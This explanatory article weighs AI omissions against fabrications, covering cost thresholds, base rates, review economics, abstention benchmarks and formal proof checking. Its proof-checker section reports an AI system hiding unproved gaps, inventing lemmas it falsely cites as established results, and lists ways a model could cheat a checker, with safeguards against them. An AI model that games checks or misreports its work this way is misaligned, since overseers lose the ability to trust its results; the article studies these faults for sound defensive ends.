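# Omissions and fabrications: matching an AI model's errors to what a task can tolerate

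## Two kinds of error and what makes a task tolerate one of them

An AI system makes an omission when it leaves out something that belongs in its output, and a fabrication when it includes something false, invented or unsupported. A meeting summary, for example, might omit the main decision or fabricate one that nobody made. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make both kinds of error. They now draft medical notes, legal briefs, computer code and security reports that people or other programs check before use.

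How much an error matters depends on the task as well as the model. A mathematician whose software checks every proof can tolerate many bad attempts for one good one. A patient whose record omits an allergy has no such check to catch the error. People were weighing two unequal errors against each other long before AI. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces one scheme for doing so to Angstrom in 1922 and to Thompson and Brier, who used it in 1955.

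### Counting the errors

Suppose a contract contains 20 problems, such as a renewal date that contradicts another clause. Model A reports 18 of them, along with 40 problems that do not exist. Model B reports 12 real problems and 2 invented ones.

In statistics, an invented problem is a false positive and a real problem the model fails to report is a false negative. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the model reports. Model A has a recall of 18/20, or 90%, and a precision of 18/58, or 31%. Model B has a recall of 60% and a precision of 86%.

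Researchers often combine the two ratios into their harmonic mean, the F1 score. It is 0.46 for model A and 0.71 for model B, so B scores higher regardless of what the contract is for or who reads the list. In 2000, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues rejected the F-measure for evaluating spam filters in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, because its weighting isn't tied to how harmful each error is relative to the other.

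Within a single model, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Lowering the threshold for reporting a problem makes the model find more real problems but also invent more. Each threshold gives a different pair of error rates, called an operating point. However, a weaker model can be worse on both, and the two kinds of error can have different causes. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) examined models that describe images and found that they sometimes left out an object, such as a spoon, that their internal attention had located correctly. The paper attributes such omissions to low confidence in turning what the model has detected into words, and fabricated objects to misleading associations learned from the training data, so fixing one kind of error may not fix the other.

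### A wrong dose and a false alarm

Some errors are both omissions and fabrications. Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 mg of a drug and the AI-written note records 50 mg. The correct dose is missing and the note contains an invented one, so a strict count gives one false negative and one false positive, which lowers both recall and precision.

Classifications differ on where to put such a case. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) classes wrong values separately from hallucinations and missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of clinical notes, groups altered facts with added ones. This grouping suits the study of review, because a reader can compare a wrong dose on the page with the source. But a reviewer still has to add the correct dose, because striking out "50 mg" removes the fabrication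 and leaves the omission.

Checking systems cause a different confusion, because a fabrication by the checker can produce an omission downstream. For a spam filter, a positive is the verdict that a message is spam. If the filter marks a genuine email as spam and deletes it, that is a false positive, but the mailbox is now missing an email that belongs there.

The same thing happens when language models write the tests used to decide whether a program is correct. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that test suites written in one pass by open models accepted only 19 to 42% of correct programs, largely because the models had invented requirements that were not in the specification. Reasoning before writing raised the share of correct programs accepted by Claude Opus 4.8's suites from 49% to 79%, but did not improve GPT-5.1's suites. An error rate for a pipeline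 like this is therefore hard to interpret unless the system that produced the output is specified.

### Three reasons to tolerate an error

Some tasks tolerate an error because it does no harm. An absurd suggestion in a list of possible product names takes only a second to read. Omissions can also be harmless. Fox and colleagues point out that a concise clinical note may legitimately leave out facts that came up in the consultation. This kind of tolerance depends on how the output is used and disappears when the use changes.

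In other tasks the error would do harm, but someone can easily find and remove it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) observes that the first widely adopted AI products were mostly those whose output people can verify in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns regulated firms, classifies tasks by how much work it takes to check an answer compared with producing it. Having a model copy dates and amounts out of documents saves work even if a person reviews every value, because looking up a value is much quicker than extracting it. When checking an answer takes nearly as much work as reaching a decision unaided, reviewing every answer cancels the saving.

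A task may also tolerate an error if another source makes up for it. In a search that runs for many rounds, a good candidate that was rejected can turn up again. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models systems that generate candidate discoveries, verify them, store those that pass and retrain on the store. Under the paper's conditions, wrongly rejecting a valid result only slows discovery, because the system keeps generating that result, but accepting an invalid one corrupts the store.

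Spam filtering shows how much these circumstances can change the harm done by the same mistake. If the filter deletes what it blocks, a legitimate message is lost for good, and Androutsopoulos and colleagues count blocking one as being as bad as letting 999 spam messages through. If the filter returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, the sender can correct the error, and they set the ratio at 9. If the filter only flags the message and leaves it in the mailbox, the owner can easily correct the error, and the ratio is 1. A related paper, *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, concluded that a filter with high precision and recall was not viable if it deleted mail, but consistently helped once such safety nets were in place.

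A second source helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) models a reader who asks an AI for the majority view of a large scientific literature. Some papers come from careful authors, who are each independently right with probability q. The rest repeat a single AI's answer. The majority view is reliable as long as the AI-written share stays below 1 − 1/(2q), but above that limit it is right only when the AI is right. If careful authors are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5%.

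### When to put an item forward

The trade between the two errors has an exact form. Let p be the probability that an item is right, C_fab the cost of a fabrication that gets through, and C_om the cost of an omission that gets through. Putting the item forward has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fab, since it does harm only if the item is wrong. Holding it back has an expected cost of p × C_om. Putting it forward is the cheaper course when (1 − p) × C_fab is less than p × C_om, which rearranges to

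p > C_fab / (C_fab + C_om).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold in general form. It depends only on r, the harm of a fabrication divided by the harm of an omission, and equals r/(1 + r).

The same spam filter therefore needs a threshold of 0.999 if it deletes messages, 0.9 if it returns them and 0.5 if it flags them. In medical screening, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, and if it does twice as much, the threshold drops to one third. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to donated kidneys, where an algorithm must either keep each organ in the normal allocation sequence or route it outside. In its main results, wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence is twice as bad as wrongly routing one out, so the algorithm should keep a kidney in sequence only when the probability that this is right is at least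 two thirds. A chatbot follows the same rule when it declines to answer a factual question because its confidence is below a stated target.

For the contract, suppose that each real problem found saves the client 60 minutes of later work, and that each invented problem raised with the other side wastes 120. Because an invented problem wastes twice the time that a real one saves, a list is worth sending without review only if more than two thirds of its items are real. Model B's list, at 86% precision, meets that threshold, and model A's, at 31%, does not. A model that attached a reliable probability to every item would do better, since the client could send the likely items and drop the others.

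Two mistakes can spoil this calculation in practice. One is measuring the costs from different baselines. Elkan's example is a widely used dataset of German loan applicants, which came with a table of costs: 5 for approving a bad customer, 1 for refusing a good one and 0 for either correct decision. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. They differ because the 1 is a forgone profit, while the 5 is an actual loss. A bank that handles one customer of each of the four types loses 4, and a bank that lends to four customers who all repay gains 4. The difference is 8, but the table puts it at 6.

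The other mistake is to trust an inaccurate probability. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) describes a group of patients whose true chance of disease is 40%. With a threshold of one third, a doctor should treat the result as positive. An overconfident model, which pushes its estimates towards 0 or 1, puts the chance at 23%. That falls below the threshold, so choosing the threshold carefully gains nothing. Elkan notes that some classifiers produce extreme probabilities but still rank cases in roughly the right order, and advises choosing the threshold by testing on real data.

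### Rare things and false alarms

Precision depends on something outside the model altogether: how common the thing sought is. This is the base rate, the share of all cases examined in which the thing is present. Call it b, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of cases without the thing that the system flags anyway. Then

precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × f).

When real cases are rare, a system with respectable recall and a respectable false-alarm rate can still produce a list that is mostly wrong. Suppose the base rate is 1%, recall is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Of 10,000 cases, 100 are real, and the system finds 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 flagged cases are real, so precision is about 15%.

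Better recall would hardly help, since precision would rise only to 17% even if the system found all 100 real cases. Raising precision to 50% with recall unchanged would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate was the limiting factor in the software's performance.

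The same reasoning applies to the contract. Suppose it has 1,000 passages, 20 of which contain one real problem each. Model A's 40 invented problems make up more than two thirds of its list, even though its false-alarm rate on the 980 sound passages is only 4%. If the same model, with the same error rates, reviewed a contract of the same length with only two problems, it would find about 1.8 of them on average and invent about 41, so its precision would fall to 4%.

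Test results can hide this effect, because a test set often contains equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Elkan gives a correction, which assumes that the cases within each class look the same in the test and in use. Suppose a detector developed on a half-and-half mixture gives a case a 90% chance of being real, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 case in 100 is real in use, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for that case fall to 9 to 99, a chance of about 8%.

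A system's own success can also lower the base rate of valid new results among its candidates. In the discovery loop that Avestimehr and colleagues model, the easy finds come first and new ones grow rarer. For each valid new result, the store takes in roughly (δ × U)/(r × M) invalid ones, where δ is the verifier's false-positive rate, U the share of candidates that are invalid, r the verifier's acceptance rate for valid candidates, and M the share that are valid and new. If a verifier passes 1% of invalid candidates and 90% of valid ones, and half of all candidates are invalid, the store gains about one invalid result for every 18 valid new ones while 10% of candidates are valid and new. When that share has dropped to 0.1%, the same verifier lets in between five and six invalid results for each valid new one.

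### Drafting and filtering

Most serious uses of AI do not send the output straight to its destination. The AI produces a draft or a list of candidates, and a person or program accepts, corrects or rejects each item. What counts is then what remains after review. Write FP and FN for the numbers of fabrications and omissions in the draft, and let the catch rate be the share of a given kind of error that the reviewer finds:

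fabrications left = FP × (1 − catch rate for fabrications)

omissions left = FN × (1 − catch rate for omissions) + good items wrongly discarded

The last term covers the same kind of mistake as the spam filter's. If a reviewer wrongly struck out one real problem in ten, model A's client would lose 1.8 finds and model B's client would lose 1.2.

Let each check in the contract take five minutes, and begin with a reviewer who judges every item correctly. Model A's 58 items take 290 minutes and model B's 14 take 70. The client pays 220 extra minutes for six extra finds, or about 37 minutes each. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what a find is worth. In general, review pays only if

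precision > cost of one check / value of one find.

Kuhle states this rule for readers deciding whether to verify a scientific paper or ignore it. It differs from the earlier threshold because a check takes the same time whether the item turns out right or wrong. If each find is worth 60 minutes, the break-even precision is 5/60, or about 8%. Both lists are well above that, but model A's list for the cleaner contract, at 4%, would fall below it.

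The rule applies to the extra items as well as to the whole list. Model A's list has 44 more items than B's and six more real problems, so the precision of the extra items is about 14%. If finding a real problem were worth only 30 minutes, the break-even precision would be 17%. Model A's whole list, at 31%, would still be worth reviewing, but a client who could have B's list instead would be worse off with A's.

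If the reviewer catches 70% of the invented problems and keeps every real one, 12 invented problems remain on model A's list and fewer than one remains on model B's. At 120 minutes per remaining invented problem, the ranking of the models reverses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems reported, of 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Invented problems reported | 40 | 2 |
| Minutes spent checking | 290 | 70 |
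| Net gain with a perfect reviewer, in minutes | 790 | 650 |
| Inventions left by a reviewer who catches 70% | 12 | 0.6 |
| Net gain with that reviewer, in minutes | −650 | 578 |

At these prices, the reviewer would have to catch about 97% of inventions before A became the better choice. In Kuhle's formula for imperfect checking, each missed invention adds its damage to the cost of review, which raises the break-even precision from 8% to 43%. That is above A's 31% and well below B's 86%.

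Checking also stops being worthwhile once the draft is good enough. In Kuhle's model, a reader should trust an item unchecked once its chance of being right exceeds 1 minus the ratio of checking time to the damage from an error, which here is about 96%. If a check took more than 40 minutes, no item would be worth checking, and the two-thirds threshold for sending items unreviewed would apply again. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search that finds more defects the longer it lasts. When a defect takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to put right after it gets through, checking is not worthwhile if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's defect rate is below that level would take 352 audited drafts with no defects.

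In Lijo's model, above that limit, a worker who knows the error rate and checks accordingly lets defects through at the same 0.85% rate however good the AI model is. A better AI model only saves time, because the worker spends less of it checking a better draft.

So the catch rate depends partly on what the reviewer believes about the draft. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that could check nine figures in each short brief against company filings. When the reviewer was told the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figure through. When it was told a rate one-tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment used only AI reviewers, and people may respond more or less sharply to a stated error rate.

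*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) found that spot checks reveal least when a long document contains only a few errors. If a reviewer samples ten claims from a brief of 20 that contains two false ones, the chance of missing both is about 24%. In a brief of 100 claims with two false ones, it is about 81%. The paper's tests drew claims at random and assumed that every sampled claim was judged correctly, which overstates the accuracy of most real reviewers.

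Reviewing a draft also catches fabrications more easily than omissions, because a reviewer can check what is written but must search for what is missing. Each invented problem on model A's list names a clause, so a reviewer can expose it by reading that clause. Finding the two problems that A failed to report means reading the whole contract, which is the job the model was supposed to do. Chen and colleagues prove that even a reviewer who judges every named candidate perfectly cannot certify that a list is complete without examining the candidates outside it or knowing independently how many there should be. When they planted errors in answer keys, two mid-sized models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but recovered only 10% and 15% of the deleted ones. GPT-5.1 looked more balanced until they corrected for its tendency to propose additions to keys that were already complete. The difficulty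 remains even when the reviewer has the original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed that models of that year, given both versions of a text, found inserted lines far more reliably than deleted ones. In tests by Fox and colleagues, it helped to list the facts in the source first and then look for each one in the draft, which turns a search for gaps into a series of ordinary checks, but this method still missed most of the omissions. How far human reviewers share the weakness is less clear, since in one study physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

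In the contract example, a reviewer who reads only the list therefore catches none of the omissions. However carefully the reviewer works, model A's client is left with two undiscovered problems and model B's client with eight. Repeating the review can remove more invented problems, but it can't find the missed ones. A client with an excellent reviewer should therefore want the longer list, but a client who must not miss anything has to pay someone to read the contract itself.

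## Answering factual questions or declining to answer

A question such as "When was she born?" has one answer, whereas a list of contract problems can be partly right. A model that is unsure of the answer must either give one and risk a fabrication or decline and leave an omission, which researchers call abstention. A wrong answer also leaves the reader without the right one, so abstaining loses only the chance of being right.

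Models have often chosen badly between answering and declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large amount of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern. A person's name, for example, doesn't predict their birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text, even if the text contains no mistakes. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays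 it gives. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, as pretraining encourages.

Later training could teach a model to decline, but the usual way of grading models discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, and a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, and so select for guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its rubric could still rank an admission of ignorance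 below a fair answer that contained fabrications.

Grading by accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older model's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher, but its rate of wrong answers is 56 points higher. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 8% as much harm as a right answer does good.

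When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer. It then got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its accuracy had been lower in the first test because it declined questions it could have answered correctly.

### Stating the price of a wrong answer

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target, t, in the question itself. The model is instructed to answer only if it is more than t confident, and is told that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With this penalty as the cost ratio, the cost threshold from the previous section equals t, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than t likely to be right.

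With a target of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for a model that is 80% sure, and −0.2 points for one that is 70% sure. A target of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% to a penalty of 9. A target of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading, and the instructions tell the model to make its best guess.

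Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and, formerly, the American SAT. Earlier tests of language models did too, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want prompts to state the penalty, and want it added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They argue that a separate hallucination test has little influence while most prominent benchmarks still reward guessing.

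In the 2026 paper, they tested whether this would change which techniques look worthwhile. They applied a simple method of reducing fabrications, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree, to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the method, even though it raised GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28. Once the prompts stated the penalty, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero. With a penalty of zero, the models never abstained and instead picked the better of their two answers.

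### Objections to confidence targets

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the research, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, so even better models will sometimes need to abstain. Questions about invented species are an example. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026), researchers gave 57 models 200 made-up species names and allowed "NA" as a reply. Individual models classified between 0.5% and 92% of the names anyway. GPT-5-nano, a small model, did best, so recognising such questions does not seem to require a large one. But the test included no real species, so it could not detect needless abstention, and a model that replied "NA" to everything would have got a perfect score.

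Another objection is that any particular target is arbitrary, because the right penalty for errors depends on the user and the task, and a benchmark's designers cannot know either. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but reply that stating the target makes grading fair even if someone picked it at random. When the penalty is unstated, a model that often declines to answer does best if the penalty is high, and one that readily guesses does best if it is low. Stating the penalty allows a single model to do best at every level by adjusting how readily it answers.

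Kalai and colleagues concede more to the objection that real users rarely state a confidence target. A model could learn to follow the targets in exam instructions and still guess when someone asks a question without one. They suggest that tests without a stated penalty could measure whether a model estimates the stakes itself, but someone would first have to decide how harmful each error is.

### Whether models follow a target

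A target works only if models respond to it, and the evidence indicates that they respond imprecisely. The four models in the 2026 study declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose. But without the extra checking step, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though its instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

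Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found the opposite fault in an older model, GPT-4o. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions, estimated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options, and varied the stated target from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the target rose, but too readily. On questions where its confidence was 80%, it should have answered until the target passed 80%, but it abstained half the time at a target of about 46%. Abstaining in this experiment meant asking a better-informed model for advice, so GPT-4o may have abstained more often than it would have if the alternative were a plain "I don't know".

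The wording of the instruction also mattered. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the target reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases before choosing one that made Gemma abstain every time at a target of 100%. A deployer who adds "answer only if you are 90% sure" to a prompt therefore needs to test its effect on the particular model.

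The same study found that models do use something like confidence when they decide whether to answer. The researchers identified a pattern of activity inside Gemma that distinguished its confident answers from its hesitant ones, then strengthened or weakened that pattern. Gemma declined to answer 66.5% of questions at the weakest setting and 7.0% at the strongest.

But abstaining more did not make Gemma much more reliable. It was right on 53.7% of the questions it answered at the least cautious setting and 59.2% at the most cautious. Those figures imply that the most cautious setting lost about 30 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 29 wrong ones, which is little better than declining questions at random. Abstention is useful only if a model mostly declines questions it would have got wrong.

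### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures what a model knows and how often it answers wrongly when it does not know. The original set, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

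Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number. The model gets no documents or search tool. It is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

A second model then gives each response one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A response that it is not certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and unattempted answers, the benchmark reports

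accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. A model that declines every question scores zero. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, a score of zero would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested, because only three scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

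The hallucination rate is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong, but it is easy to misread as the share of all responses. A model with 68% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 70% gives wrong answers to 70% of the remaining 32% of questions, or about 22% of the total. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% on the original test, but its accuracy was 16%, so it too was wrong on about 22% of all questions. The first model would still give more than four times as many correct answers.

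### Two current models and the price at which they tie

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 of the benchmark has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, so scores are not comparable with those from the previous version.

On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* board, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 48. Claude Fable 5.1 was third with 46 but had the highest accuracy, 68%.

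The remaining figures for Carbon and Fable follow from the definitions. Fable's accuracy minus its share of wrong answers is 46%, so it was wrong on 22% of questions, a hallucination rate of about 69%. For Carbon, let c now stand for the share of right answers. The share of wrong answers is 0.11 × (1 − c), and c minus that share is 0.54. Solving for c gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon declined or gave a partial answer on the remaining 37% or so, compared with only 10% for Fable.

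Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The table gives derived scores per 100 questions at several penalties, assuming that neither model changes its behaviour.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 0.54 | 35% | 56 | 56 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 4 | 80% | −20 | 40 |

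The two models tie where Fable's extra right answers exactly pay for its extra wrong ones:

break-even penalty = (68 − 58.6) / (22 − 4.6) ≈ 0.54.

Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.60. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. This might be the case for someone looking for leads who will check each one anyway. Carbon is the better choice for filling a database that nobody will check. At a penalty of 4, Fable's answers would do more harm than good, so leaving every entry blank would be better.

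The assumption of fixed behaviour matters because each model's figures describe how it behaved under one instruction, which was to answer only when confident. GPT-5-mini went from declining most questions to declining almost none when its instructions changed. Carbon might also answer more if told to guess, and Fable might decline more if told that a wrong answer loses 4 points. The table is therefore a guide for using the models under instructions like the benchmark's. A deployer who can change the prompt should measure both models again after changing it.

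A low hallucination rate is not enough to choose a model by, either. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. To avoid relying on one penalty, Artificial Analysis counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall Intelligence Index and gives accuracy twice the weight. As a result, a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and earn a third of the credit available for this benchmark, even though its net score would be zero.

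### What a test of short answers leaves out

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall unaided, but many deployed systems can search. A model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can then look up the answer instead of declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models with limited knowledge, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit these systems. They also argue that recall still matters when search is available, since a model that does not understand an acronym may search for the wrong thing. The benchmark does not test how well a model decides when to search or uses the results, so its scores may not predict how the same models rank with search switched on.

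A single grade per question cannot show what a long answer leaves out. A page about a person's life contains dozens of claims, and a careful writer can omit a doubtful date and still write the rest. The scoring also gives no credit for vague but useful answers. If the true date is 30 September, "some time in autumn" is correct and may be all the reader needs, but it scores zero, the same as declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and abstain) also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

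Jackson and colleagues also deliberately chose hard questions, ones that only an expert would be expected to answer, and tested them against leading models. Models would probably give fewer wrong answers to ordinary questions, and the gap between two models might be larger or smaller.

### Teaching a model when to abstain

Some models contain better information about when to abstain than their behaviour suggests. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small open models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary facts. Just before a model produced its first word, the researchers compared how strongly it favoured words that begin an answer and words that begin a refusal.

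This difference was higher for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The models could therefore tell the two types apart fairly well, but they still leaned towards answering on 27% of unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to typically about 5% of each model's components. Components in the early layers built up a preference for answering, and those in later layers reduced it, but often not by enough.

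A small classifier trained on the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preferences did. It also cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5, so the gain did not come simply from abstaining more. The improvement carried over to benchmarks not used in training. However, for answerable questions, the study scored only whether a model tried to answer, not whether its answer was correct.

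In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) studied questions that do have answers, which the model may or may not know. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model, and a scoring rule equivalent to Kalai's, with targets of 65% and 85%. Even with the target stated in the prompt, the untrained model answered 79% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA and got 43% of those answers wrong, which scored worse than declining every question.

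The researchers first tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. They varied the training in three ways. Each variation had a positive effect on average, but the results differed too much between runs to establish a gain. One difficulty they identify is that the training compares several sampled responses to each question. If all of them attempt an answer, a higher penalty for answering lowers every score equally and leaves the comparison unchanged, so the model learns nothing about the target. It gets a direct signal about the penalty only when some of the samples abstain.

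A separate checker worked better and took far less computing time. The researchers had the model write four answers to each of 2,000 questions, then trained a modified copy of the model to predict which answers were right. The system showed an answer only if its predicted probability of being right exceeded the target. They compared this checker with a simpler filter, for which they asked the original model whether its answer was true and adjusted the resulting probability using 500 further questions.

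On TriviaQA, averaged over the two targets, the checker raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%, reducing both omissions and fabrications. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% target, where the simpler filter had let through only two answers to 2,000 questions. The checker answered about 21% of those questions, and 89% of its answers were right.

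The gain did not fully carry over to other questions. On NQ-Open, which draws on questions people typed into Google, the same checker answered only 9.5% of questions and got 43% of those wrong. On average, it scored better than the simpler filter but slightly worse than declining every question. Part of this was due to strict grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 marked wrong were right. Correcting those labels brought the checker's score closer to zero but not above it.

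## Proofs and programs that a machine can check

A model rarely needs to decline a question when a program can reject its wrong answers. A bad attempt then wastes only the computing time needed to produce and check it, so the user can have the model try many times and keep whatever passes. This works best for formal proofs, because the check is nearly perfect. Tests for ordinary computer programs are less reliable, especially when a model writes the tests.

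### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a proof checker in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks each finished proof against the rules of logic. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", which lets the rest of the file compile, but Lean records the gap as an unproved assumption.

Models use such gaps to cover fabrications. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write Lean proofs and revise them in response to Lean's error messages. The researchers examined some of its best failed attempts. Often the system had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when told not to. In other attempts it invented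 lemmas, left them unproved and described them as established results from the literature. A busy referee might believe such a citation, but Lean requires a proof, so none of these attempts counted as a solution.

A proof that compiles without errors is not enough when its author is a model that might cheat. The model could prove a slightly different theorem, redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, assume the conclusion as an axiom or switch off the kernel's checks. To prevent this, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator accepts a proof only if the statement and every definition behind it are identical to a trusted copy and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. It also rechecks the whole proof in the kernel from scratch. The user still has to trust the kernel, Comparator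 and the sealed environment it runs in. *RAIN* (2026) applies similar safeguards in Rocq, another proof checker, to proofs about software, and disregards the AI agent's report that it has succeeded.

This kind of checker catches almost every false proof, but it can reject or miss valid work. In *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), an older checker rejected two valid proofs because it ran out of computing resources. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, for example because the argument relies on a known theorem that nobody has added to Lean's library.

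### The price of many attempts

Once the checker has removed the fabrications, only the unsolved problems and the computing bill are left to count. *OEIS Open* is a set of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, or 30%, with one attempt at each and a limit of $50 per attempt. AlphaProof Nexus had settled 44 of the same conjectures a few months earlier.

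The average successful attempt by Opus cost $10. Including the 345 failed attempts, and assuming each ran up to the limit, the total was about $18,700, or $127 for each conjecture settled. Adamczewski estimates that the share of conjectures solved rises by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending.

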